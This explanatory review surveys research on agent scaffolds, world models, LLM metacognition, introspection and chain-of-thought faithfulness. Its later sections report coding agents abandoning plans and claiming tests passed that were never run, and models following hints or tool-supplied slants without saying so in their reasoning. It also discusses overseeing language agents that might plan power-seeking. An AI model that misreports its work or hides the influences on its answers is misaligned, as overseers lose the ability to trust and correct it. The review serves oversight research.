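An agent that chooses at random must have a failure rate below one half. The reason is easy to see in the button game. An agent that tosses a fair coin wins half the time whatever the odds are, which is always at least half as often as the best bet would win. It therefore meets the standard for δ = 0.5 without any information about the gripper. Below that rate, the agent has to favour the better bet whenever the odds are lopsided enough. With m tries, the error is at most

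√( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L / (3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For the gripper with 100 tries and δ = 0.2, this guarantees an error of at most 5.9 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

The result for partial observability is stranger, because it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can still achieve the goals in the proof by moving at random, since it will eventually take the right action in the right state often enough. This works only because the goals have no deadline. The agent's only real decision is which button to press first, which it can't decide well without the right odds. But the goals refer to the true states, so the agent may succeed without being able to tell. Cifuentes acknowledges that the theorem can fail if the goals refer to observations instead. When every state looks the same, an agent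 can be optimal at those goals and contain no information about how the world changes.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. The robot could choose between dropping the block on the next try and picking it up s times in a row without a drop. If the drop rate is 10%, a perfect agent switches to betting on the drop at s = 22, which means the rate must be between about 9.9% and 10.3%. This method uses goals less than a quarter as deep.

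Ordinary partial observability also requires memory. In the key game, the readings "A, A, A" and "B, B, A" end in the same observation, but the first makes room A 98% likely and the second makes room B 80% likely. An agent that remembers only the last reading has to treat them alike, so it bets badly in at least one case. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that if an agent does well on average at bets about future observations, its memory must distinguish histories that call for opposite, confident bets. The theorem doesn't require a minimum standard on every goal, and it allows random choices. It applies only to distinctions that the bets test. Yes-or-no bets also don't show how confident the agent should be, so Nayebi recovers that by having the agent compare each event with lotteries of known odds.

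*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must work out which of several environments they are in. For example, two office buildings might have identical junctions, with the lift on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have a different memory in each building when it reaches the junction. That memory could be as simple as the label "building 1", which contains no probabilities. Yamin and colleagues prove that approximately reconstructing the local effects of actions requires a stronger condition, which is that the memory is good enough to predict how well each action would do on a set of one-step test goals.

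### The theorem does not say where the model is

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. Their theorem is about the policy, the complete mapping from histories and goals to actions. If an agent consists of a network, a file and some control code, its policy is whatever these produce together. The theorem requires information about how the world works to be somewhere in the agent, but not necessarily in the network, so it does not rule out scaffolding. Richens and colleagues do not discuss scaffolds, so this application of the theorem is an inference, but it follows directly from their definition of an agent.

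The paper's own experiments support this. The agents used an explicit model, estimated from random exploration, to plan their actions. The extraction procedure recovered that model from the actions alone, so it would have worked equally well if a person had entered the probabilities by hand.

As with the belief table in the key game, putting false numbers in the scaffold would help show whether the world model is in the scaffold or the network. Suppose a file gives the gripper's drop rate as 10%, and an engineer changes it to 20%. An agent that relies on the file will then switch buttons at k = 20, while one whose network supplies its own estimate will still switch at 10. The extraction procedure alone can't distinguish the two agents, because they would make the same bets before the edit.

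The theorem about myopic agents suggests that a scaffold could hold the map, the odds and the plan for making a cup of tea, and give the network one order at a time, such as "be holding the handle at the next step". The network would need to pick the action that best carries out each order, but not estimate how likely the action is to work or work out what should come next. The scaffold would use the odds to choose, for example, between carrying the cup and the pot together and making two trips. The whole system could then meet the standard for deep goals, and would therefore contain a world model, while the network inside it remained myopic. This too is an inference, since nobody in this line of work has built and tested such a system.

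It also depends on each order taking only a single step. If a coding scaffold gives its network the order "fix the failing test", the task takes many steps, and the network needs to predict the effects of its edits unless the scaffold divides the work further. And the theorem shows only that a network with short-sighted goals doesn't need a world model. A large language model may well have learned one from text, whatever orders it receives.

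Results about memory support the idea that the necessary information can be stored outside the network. Nayebi, like Yamin and colleagues, defines memory as any function of the agent's history, so a table that code updates by Bayes' rule counts, as does a pattern of activations. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) also count marks in the environment, such as the folded corner of a page. They prove that if seeing one thing guarantees that the agent saw another earlier, the agent can drop the earlier observation from its record without losing any information about what comes next.

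In one of their experiments, small agents learned to find a goal on a grid, with or without a visible path. An agent with a path and 16 adjustable weights per action collected more reward than one with no path and 64 weights per action. Martin and colleagues interpret this as memory moving from the agent into the environment. But they had drawn the path in advance along the shortest route to the goal, so it showed the agent where to go as well as where it had been. It may have worked more as directions than as a record of the agent's past. In either case, the environment held information that the agent would otherwise have had to store.

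### Someone has to supply the scaffold's model

A world model kept outside the network still has to be built. A person or a language model can write it, or a program can estimate it by counting what happens, as in the experiments on random worlds. If a language model writes it, some of the knowledge in it probably comes from trained weights.

The timing of learning also matters. In the button game, the agent has to bet on its first move. A scaffold that starts with an empty file and learns the drop rate by trial and error doesn't meet the standard until it has tried often enough, however well it learns. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will need to learn some things during the task wherever nobody can model the environment in advance. A scaffold that learns well can therefore replace a model supplied beforehand, but only if the early mistakes are tolerable.

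So a capable agent needs a world model, in the theorem's sense, but its network need not have learned it. The theorem rules out one of the three meanings of "substitute", because no scaffold can make a world model unnecessary for an agent with this degree of general skill. It doesn't settle the other two, which are whether a scaffold can match a learned agent's score and whether it costs less.

### How far the theorems reach

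The standard of competence is very demanding. Lu and colleagues prove that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions from the current state alone, it can't keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 100% as goals become arbitrarily deep. Small shortfalls compound. An agent that is 1% less likely than the best possible one to complete each leg of a journey is less than half as likely to complete all of a 69-leg journey. The result doesn't contradict the original theorem, which sets a maximum depth and whose proof uses only about as many goals as there are tries. But it means one can't expect to extract an ever more accurate model from a real agent simply by posing deeper goals.

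Lu and colleagues therefore certify a model one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that isolate a single transition, one can estimate that transition's probability from the agent's choices, and the error is especially small when the failure rate is low. For goals the agent does badly on, they show that one can construct a false world in which the same behaviour would look competent, so behaviour alone is a poor guide to the truth there. Their method needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions to certify, so it suits auditing an agent in an environment the auditor already understands.

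An agent that is good at only some things may need only part of a model. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove that agents which can carry out intentions expressed in language must have *partial* world models, covering the *affordances*, or combinations of situation and action that can achieve what the user wants. In their robotics tests, partial models left fewer options to search and earned higher rewards than full ones, so a full model may even be a handicap in simulated or physical tabletop tasks of this kind. This fits the taxi networks, which could handle ordinary journeys with a map that was wrong almost everywhere else.

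Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the policy contains the information. Richens and colleagues stress that they do not prove the agent uses a world model to plan.

The assumptions about the world also differ greatly from the conditions most agents work in. The agent must always be able to return to its starting state so that it can repeat a task, such as picking up a block, 100 times. A robot that smashes the block on the third try can't do this. The gripper's drop rate must stay the same, although real grippers wear out. There must also be a finite number of states and, in the original theorem, they must be fully visible, whereas an agent in an office or a large code base sees only a small part of its surroundings at a time.

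## Can a scaffold supply the self-knowledge that a model lacks?

The theorems about world models concern what an agent must know about its surroundings. An agent also needs to recognize mistakes in its own reasoning. Control, the half of metacognition that acts on doubts, is easy to build outside the model. A few lines of code can stop an agent, make it check an answer or make it ask a person, whatever the model would have done. Monitoring, the half that detects possible mistakes, is harder to build because the code needs a signal that differs between right and wrong answers, and that signal has to come from either the model or an independent test of its answers.

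### Calibration and sensitivity

Suppose two agents answer the same ten questions and attach a confidence to each answer. Both get seven right and three wrong.

| Question | Result | Agent A's confidence | Agent B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | right | 70% | 95% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 85% |
| 8 | wrong | 70% | 90% |
| 9–10 | wrong | 70% | 80% |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, because it assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right. Agent B is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 90.5%. But if a person has time to check only three answers, Agent B is far more useful, because its three least confident answers include two of its three mistakes. Agent A's confidence doesn't help choose which answers to check, so three checks would find 0.9 mistakes on average.

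Agent B has *metacognitive sensitivity*, which Agent A lacks. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Agent B's answers form 21 such pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 20 of them, so its AUROC is 0.95. Agent A's is 0.5, the level of chance. The Brier score combines calibration with sensitivity and is almost the same for both agents, at 0.210 for A and 0.213 for B.

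*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a similar pair of imaginary models to show that a standard calibration measure gives a better score to the less useful one. A scaffold can correct bad calibration but can't supply missing sensitivity. Given a long enough record, code could replace Agent B's "80%" with the share of its 80% answers that turned out right. No conversion would help Agent A, because it gives the same number to all its answers, right or wrong.

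An agent may have a high AUROC partly because it is good at the task, so psychologists also compare confidence with task ability. Suppose an agent judges whether statements are true, and accepts 84% of the true ones and 16% of the false ones. Its ability, *d′* ("d-prime"), is

d′ = z(0.84) − z(0.16) ≈ 1 − (−1) = 2

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. *Meta-d′* is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce confidence ratings as informative as the agent's. If meta-d′ is 1.2, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.6, so the agent's confidence reflects only part of the evidence behind its answers. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends this framework for AI systems whenever it can be used.

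A ratio well below 1 suggests that an engineer could get more out of the same model, perhaps just by asking differently. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes a simple example. When models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, more than three-quarters of the ratings fall on just three numbers. A scale from 0 to 20 gave consistently more informative ratings.

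The ratio needs a choice between two alternatives, which an open question such as "Who wrote *Emma*?" doesn't offer. Cacioli applied it to trivia questions anyway, then withdrew the results after finding that this use forces the ratio close to 1. The survey appears to rely on the withdrawn analysis when it reports that training on human feedback may weaken self-monitoring in science.

Cacioli had to correct a second error. An automatic scorer had marked many long but correct answers as wrong, which made it look as if more accurate models always had less informative confidence. After the correction, that pattern weakened on one set of questions and vanished on another. A finding more useful to scaffold builders survived. Among four small models, those with the most informative confidence gained the most accuracy from skipping questions on which their confidence was low, and accuracy alone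 did not predict the gain.

### Does better reasoning bring better self-monitoring?

Models learn something about their own reliability. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.87, though the figure is rough because the model made so few mistakes. Training can also improve this self-knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) raised the AUROC of three small Qwen models to about 0.75.

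Better reasoning doesn't automatically give a model self-knowledge, according to Liu and colleagues. In the work they review, Barkan and colleagues found that leading models could predict their own success better than chance, but reasoning models were no better at this than other models. Sha and colleagues found that long reasoning improved models' answers but made it harder for models to assess them. In some model families, the smallest reasoning model was the best at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. But their tasks only involved manipulating digits, so these results may not hold for ordinary problems.

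However, larger models generally monitor themselves better, and Cash and Oppenheimer found that GPT-5, unlike GPT-4o, could describe how it had weighed the factors in a decision about as well as people can. But according to the survey, the evidence on model size comes either from models below 9 billion parameters or from commercial ones of unknown size. Most of the studies also predate the strongest models of late 2026.

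### Delegation games

Language models are trained on a great deal of human introspection, so they can produce convincing accounts of their own thinking whether or not the accounts are true. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore borrowed a method from animal research and studied how models act when uncertain, rather than relying on their self-reports.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, whose earlier results are in the prompt. To maximise the team's score, the model should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman compared these decisions with the model's results on the same questions in an earlier test, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. The correlation never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions.

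The correlation reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman instead measured doubt by how widely the model had spread its probability over the possible answers. This suggests that the models had an internal signal but made limited use of it. Other habits also interfered, as several models passed on questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at them, and OpenAI's models almost always delegated too little.

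Most of these models would have done better by giving every question to whichever player had the better record, which earns the team that player's score. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever beat this rule, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions, and most teams fell well short of it. The rule requires testing each player beforehand, but no insight into any particular answer.

In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, a model must work out what it would have said. After allowing for the changes that happen whenever a question is repeated, even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Ackerman could rule out random guessing, deliberately implausible answers and added noise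 as explanations for the changes. A scaffold would make this game trivial by storing the first answer and putting it in the prompt.

### Injecting a thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested self-knowledge more directly by changing a model's internal state and asking the model about it. Lindsey, of the AI company Anthropic, recorded the activations that a word such as "bread" produced in a Claude model and subtracted the average for other words. The difference represented bread, and Lindsey could add it to the model's activations while the model read a prompt unrelated to bread. In the prompt, Lindsey explained that researchers sometimes inject thoughts and asked whether the model noticed one.

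At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the concept's name, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. The injections also didn't make it say "yes" to unrelated questions. The model still failed in most trials. In one, with "ocean" injected, it said it noticed nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

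*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how this works in the open model Gemma 3 27B. By default, a group of features called "gates" pushes the answer towards "No". An injected concept activates many other features, each of which is weak evidence that something has changed. Together they suppress the gates, which allows a "Yes". When the researchers switched the top gates back on, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

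The ability to detect injections comes from a late stage of training. Before that stage, Gemma claimed to notice an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another open model gained the ability when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Models may also have more of this ability than they show. Removing Gemma's tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, with a false-alarm rate of 7.3%. A small trained adjustment to the activations raised detection by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms.

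### The case against introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that experiments like these don't establish introspection in a strong sense, for which they set two conditions. The first, *privileged access*, requires a model's report to depend on something in its internal state that nobody could work out from the input alone. The second, *second-order computation*, requires the report to come from a representation about the model's own representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

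Singh and colleagues first examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who sorted sentences into two groups by the activations each sentence produced in a model. The model received examples labelled by group and had to classify new sentences. It succeeded, but a simple classifier that used only the words, before the network had processed them, did at least as well, so the model may not have needed to read its own activations. When Singh and colleagues based the groups on an arbitrary pattern of activation, unrelated to what the sentences meant, the model did little better than always choosing the more common group.

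A second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, gave a model a prompt with a false claim (the capital of France is Rome) that contradicted something it had learned (the capital is Paris). The model had to predict which belief was stronger in its activations. A classifier that saw only the names "France" and "Rome" predicted this at least as well as the model did. So neither experiment meets the first condition.

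Concept injection does meet this requirement, because the injection isn't in the prompt. The objection is that "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate these two claims, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, frequently reported these prompts as injections. They couldn't tell the prompts from injections even when "the text was manipulated" was one of the options.

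Even a perfect score wouldn't meet the second condition. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of its activations passed a threshold, and be right every time, without representing anything about its own thoughts. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they don't claim that models can't introspect. They accept that training could probably teach models to tell the two kinds of trial apart.

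The critique weakens Lindsey's evidence but doesn't overturn it. Lindsey defined introspection by what a model can do and conceded that the experiments didn't directly show second-order representations. In another test, Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while naming a concept Lindsey had injected as they read it, so they can sometimes distinguish the text from the injected concept. Singh and colleagues had no way to inject concepts into Claude. But the circuit in Gemma is what we would expect from a general alarm for unusual activity, which fits the critics' account.

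An engineer can use an alarm without settling whether it amounts to introspection. Whether the model has privileged access to its own states matters more in practice. If a classifier that reads only the question can predict a model's report about itself, a scaffold can use the classifier instead of the report.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the reverse case, in which the model contains the information but its answers don't reflect it. Ferrara altered the computation of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were essentially at chance (AUROC 0.5007). A simple classifier trained on the activations detected the change 95.8% of the time in one model and 75% in another, and a model trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly. Larger models in the other experiments did better than chance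 without such training, so the failure isn't universal. But a scaffold with access to the activations may get more information from them than from the model's answers.

### Acting on the model's own doubts

The scaffold in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* leaves the model's confidence signal unchanged and adds a way to act on it. The nine models tested in the paper were more often right when they reported high confidence, but they didn't consistently reason for longer when their confidence was low.

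In the scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimates its chance of success before it attempts a problem, and afterwards the chance that its answer is right. A small classifier uses these two estimates to decide whether to accept the answer or try again. The researchers fitted the classifier to 100 separate problems with known answers, so it reflects how well Claude's confidence has predicted correct answers. On each new attempt, Claude sees the earlier answers and the reasons for doubting them, but not the earlier reasoning, which could lead it to repeat the same mistake. If there are several attempts, a final call selects one without access to the confidence scores, because they don't reliably rank attempts at the same problem.

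On 1,859 questions in science, coding and visual reasoning, the results were:

| Method | Final answer right | At least one attempt right | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | – | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Self-critique and revision | 52.4% | 56.6% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, then an aggregator | 53.7% | 60.5% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Retries based on confidence | 56.9% | 62.2% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

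Acting on the model's doubts therefore beat giving every question four attempts, at little more than half the cost. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 74.6% on hard coding problems but fell from 95.4% to 94.7% on easy ones. The scaffold found a correct answer to more questions than the four-attempt method, with fewer attempts, so telling the model what had been doubtful probably helped, as well as choosing when to retry.

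### Where else a warning can come from

When the model's stated confidence isn't good enough, a scaffold can look for another signal:

| Method | Signal | Does it come from the model being judged? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | how often separate answers agree | yes |
| Trained estimator | activations, or the text of the reasoning | yes for activations; for text, the judgement comes from a second model |
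| Critic | a written judgement of the answer | yes if the model criticises itself, otherwise no |
| Test against the world | what happens when something runs or measures the answer | no |

The simplest method is repeated sampling, in which the scaffold asks the model the same question several times and treats disagreement as a warning. This catches mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next but not those the model makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, five independent attempts will all produce that answer 59% of the time, and the scaffold will give no warning.

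A trained estimator learns from examples which answers tend to be wrong. Ferrara's classifier is similar, but it detected tampering rather than mistakes. Another type, a *process reward model*, is a separate network that reads a solution and scores each step. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, compared such scores with internal signals from three small language models, such as how spread out their probabilities were over the next token. The scores and signals agreed fairly well on school mathematics and much less on harder problems. Because the study treated the reward model's scores as correct, the weaker agreement could mean that either the scores or the signals had become less reliable. A separate estimator doesn't depend on the model's present state, but it has its own limits and can miss the same errors as the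 model if both learned from similar material.

Earlier work on self-critique shows why a critic's independence matters. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models trying to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback could end up less accurate. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly reported that GPT-4 failed to criticise its own graph colourings. But reasoning models now routinely review their work, and self-critique raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 48.3% to 52.4%, so the 2023 finding no longer holds as a general rule.

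The older problem persists, though. With self-critique, Claude produced a right answer at some point for 56.6% of the questions but finished with one for only 52.4%, so it replaced a right answer with a wrong one on about one question in 24. Liu and colleagues also describe work by Lu and colleagues in which reasoning models reinforced their errors by reflecting on them. Using a different model as the critic removes the most obvious source of shared mistakes, but its judgement is still an opinion, and the scaffold needs some evidence of how often the critic is right.

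A test against the world can expose an error even when the model is confident, which an impasse in Soar can't do, because the test's result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. In the key game, a short program that applies Bayes' rule would catch a model that had counted a reading twice. Software tests and VAL can likewise catch errors in code and plans. When a test fails, the scaffold can follow a fixed rule, such as trying again or stopping to report the problem.

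A test that the model writes can repeat the model's mistakes, just as a domain file can. Many answers also have no quick test, such as a forecast about next year or a judgement that a summary is fair. For those, the scaffold can require a person's approval every time, which needs no signal but takes up the person's attention. It can instead rely on a model's confidence, but then it will miss mistakes that the model makes without showing doubt.

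## Does writing down beliefs and plans show what the agent will act on?

Explicit structure also appeals to people because they can read it. An operator who sees a belief table or a written plan might catch a mistake or a dangerous intention before the agent acts on it, but only if the agent's actions follow what is written.

### The safety argument for readable agents

Herd (2023) argued in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* that agents built from a language model and a scaffold could be easier to keep safe than other advanced AI, because their goals and much of their thinking are in ordinary language. A user can write the agent's goals in English, including avoiding harm and accepting correction. The scaffold can keep putting those goals back into the prompt, check plans against them and alert a person when a plan might violate them. Herd did not consider this a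 complete solution, because the text might not reflect the processing that produces it and a capable agent will write far more than anyone can read.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) made a stronger claim in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Their "language agents" store beliefs, desires and plans as sentences in files, and a program determines how the language model uses each kind of sentence. They contrast these agents with a robot that engineers rewarded for raising the underside of a red Lego brick. The engineers hoped it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it flipped the brick over instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent can be told to stack the bricks, and that people can read its plan. If the plan involves seizing power, a person or a weaker AI can notice and stop the agent.

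Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the language model itself remains opaque, but argue that people's neurons are opaque too, and we still explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires. In two illustrative calculations, their estimate of the chance that people disastrously lose control of human-level AI falls from about 10% to 1.9% or 0.05%, but they assumed the reductions behind these figures rather than measuring them.

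They also considered whether the language model might have goals of its own. They replied that the model isn't told that its outputs drive an agent, and that it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it. The first reply is weaker now that developers train models to call tools and act as agents. The second still holds to some extent where the memory is plain text.

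### Readable, accurate and in control

Calling a record "inspectable" can mean three different things. In the key game, where the agent's table might give room A a probability of 80%, they come apart like this:

| Property | What it means for the table | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | a person can understand "room A: 80%" | show it to someone |
| Accurate | 80% is the right figure, given the readings | recompute it from the log |
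| Drives the action | the agent would choose differently if the figure were 20% | change the figure and watch |

An agent can write down its reasoning clearly and then not act on it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 played poker and had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it would need for a call to break even, a rule and a decision. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance of winning and a break-even chance of 16.7%. Its rule was to raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than five points, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". The estimate was good enough for this decision, since a separate simulation also recommended raising.

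Haiku broke the written rule in this way in about 11% of its decisions, and DeepSeek-Reasoner in about 3%. All but one of Haiku's 218 violations were on the cautious side, so they weren't random slips in arithmetic. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved the rate, from 13.9% to 6.8%. The prompt had dictated the rule word for word, although Wang describes it as the agent's own. Scaffolding can therefore make a model write down a rule without ensuring that the model follows it.

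The last line of the record, where the models stated their decision in a fixed field, was much more reliable. Their action differed from it only 0.7% to 1.8% of the time. An operator can trust that line, but it comes just before the action, so the operator gets little warning.

### What coding agents plan, do and report

Written plans give more warning of what an agent will do. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents. They compared the agents' stated plans, their reports of what they had done, and the scaffold's automatic log of every command.

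In sessions with a stated plan, agents abandoned about 28% of the planned steps. This figure is rough because the study sorted actions into only six types, so a plan to edit one file counted as carried out if the agent edited any file. Also, a language model extracted the planned steps, and about a fifth of them weren't in the agent's text. Straying from the plan had no relation to whether developers later changed the agent's code, so it was no sign of bad work.

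The agents' final reports referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. Unsupported claims are a more serious problem. One agent reported that all tests passed, although the log contained searches through the test files but no test run. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. They drew the 99 from claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so the share for all claims may be quite different.

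Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also conclude that when an agent strays from its plan, its report drifts back towards the plan. Their measure produces part of this pattern automatically. If the log contains every planned step in order, it must match the report at least as well as the plan does, whatever the report contains. Drift could therefore appear only in sessions where the agent strayed.

### The belief-action gap

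An agent may fail because its beliefs about its situation are wrong or because it doesn't act on correct beliefs. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure these two causes separately. In its experiment, the open model gpt-oss-20b moved around a 9 × 9 text grid, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four directions.

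The model kept no written belief record. The researchers instead trained probes to read its position, and the state of the key and door, from its activations. They inferred how much it valued each position from the moves it made. With a belief b and these values, they could split the expected loss from a move, its *regret*, into two parts:

belief-action gap = (best average value of any single move under b) − (average value of the chosen move under b)

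value of perfect information = (average value if the agent knew the true state before moving) − (best average value of any single move under b)

In the key game, an agent that is 80% sure of room A expects 6 points from opening door A and −6 from opening door B. If it knew where the key was, it would get 10. An agent that opens door B has a regret of 16, of which 12 comes from acting against its own belief and 4 from not knowing where the key is. An agent that opens door A has a regret of 4, all from not knowing where the key is.

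Okcu and colleagues compared the moves gpt-oss-20b made when forced to answer at once with those it made after reasoning. The averages over 3,194 decisions were:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Spread of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less precise. In states the probes hadn't been trained on, they identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% after. The gap between moves and decoded beliefs also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right both before and after reasoning. In those decisions the network contained the information, but the model still often made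 a move that looked poor by its own apparent values.

The size of the fall is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers fitted separate values to the moves before and after reasoning, so the two gaps aren't on quite the same scale. In new states, the first set of values predicted only 29.2% of moves and the second predicted 45.2%, while guessing would get 25%. If the inferred values predict an agent's moves badly, the moves will look inconsistent with its beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. The blurring of the belief may also be harmless, because the grid stays in the prompt and the model may not need to keep its position in the activations that the probes read.

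There is more direct evidence, though very little of it. In three cases, the model walked into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly said that the way was blocked. However, the question may have led the model to use information that it hadn't used when it moved.

The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced a choice, to see when the model settled on its move. It typically settled halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text clearly stated the choice, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. Changes in preference rarely came with a corrected belief. The preferred move changed 682 times, and the accuracy of the model's answers about its surroundings changed in only 14 of those cases.

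Even so, the written reasoning strongly affected the model's move. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model the grid from one decision and part of the reasoning from another, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the reasoning and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that went with the grid. Adding one sentence that endorsed the model's second choice switched its preference every time when it was less than 70% sure of its eventual move, and 62.5% of the time when it was at least 95% sure.

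Editing the activations had much less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random push. Replacing the whole state of the last 12 reasoning tokens worked in 20.8%. The researchers had no edit known to work on this model for comparison, so these edits may have failed because they were the wrong ones. A scaffold works mainly through text, so it helps that text can steer the agent, although wrong text can steer it too.

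### Does written reasoning contain the reasons?

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer without containing everything that affects it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes information that reaches the answer through the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before answering, from information that bypasses it. The reasoning doesn't show an operator what bypassed it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an older experiment in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions cut accuracy by up to 36%, but the models' reasoning never mentioned the order.

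Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini responded to this problem in 2023. They argued that nobody would give a language agent a biased prompt, and reported that GPT-4 had resisted the biased prompts they tried. Later tests make both responses hard to defend.

In the usual test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and check whether a model that switches to the hinted answer mentions the hint. Anthropic reported in 2025 that reasoning models often did not mention it, and later announced that its newer models followed hints too rarely for the test to work. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 project at the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that all thirty models it tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still followed wrong hints. Every model was more likely to acknowledge relying on a hint when the hint was wrong than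 when it was right, which is somewhat reassuring because following a wrong hint leads to a wrong answer. However, the GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often and rarely acknowledged it.

These rates are uncertain. Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts to be much less faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and outsiders can see only a summary of the newest models' reasoning, which may omit an acknowledgement that was in the full text. Although *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that a mention may be missing only because the reasoning was cut short, an operator still lacks the reason, whatever caused the omission.

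Agents get much of their information through tools, and their written reasoning is less likely to show how that information shaped their answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open models signs of a user's views, such as political leanings, and examined answers that followed those views. All 15 models were less likely to record the decision to tailor their answer when the same words came from a tool than when they came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the view from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. Asking them to name their sources narrowed the gap between tool and user message for only seven models. So an agent can pick up a slant from ordinary material that its scaffold fetches, even if nobody writes a biased prompt.

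How much the written reasoning matters also depends on the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions by small open models, put an error into one step and made the model continue from there. With Gemma 2 9B, the error led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. Jia and Mu attribute nearly all the variation to difficulty, but the kind of error also seems to matter. On a multi-step arithmetic task, a wrong number carried through to the answer 64.5% of the time, while misleading sentences did so less than a quarter of the time.

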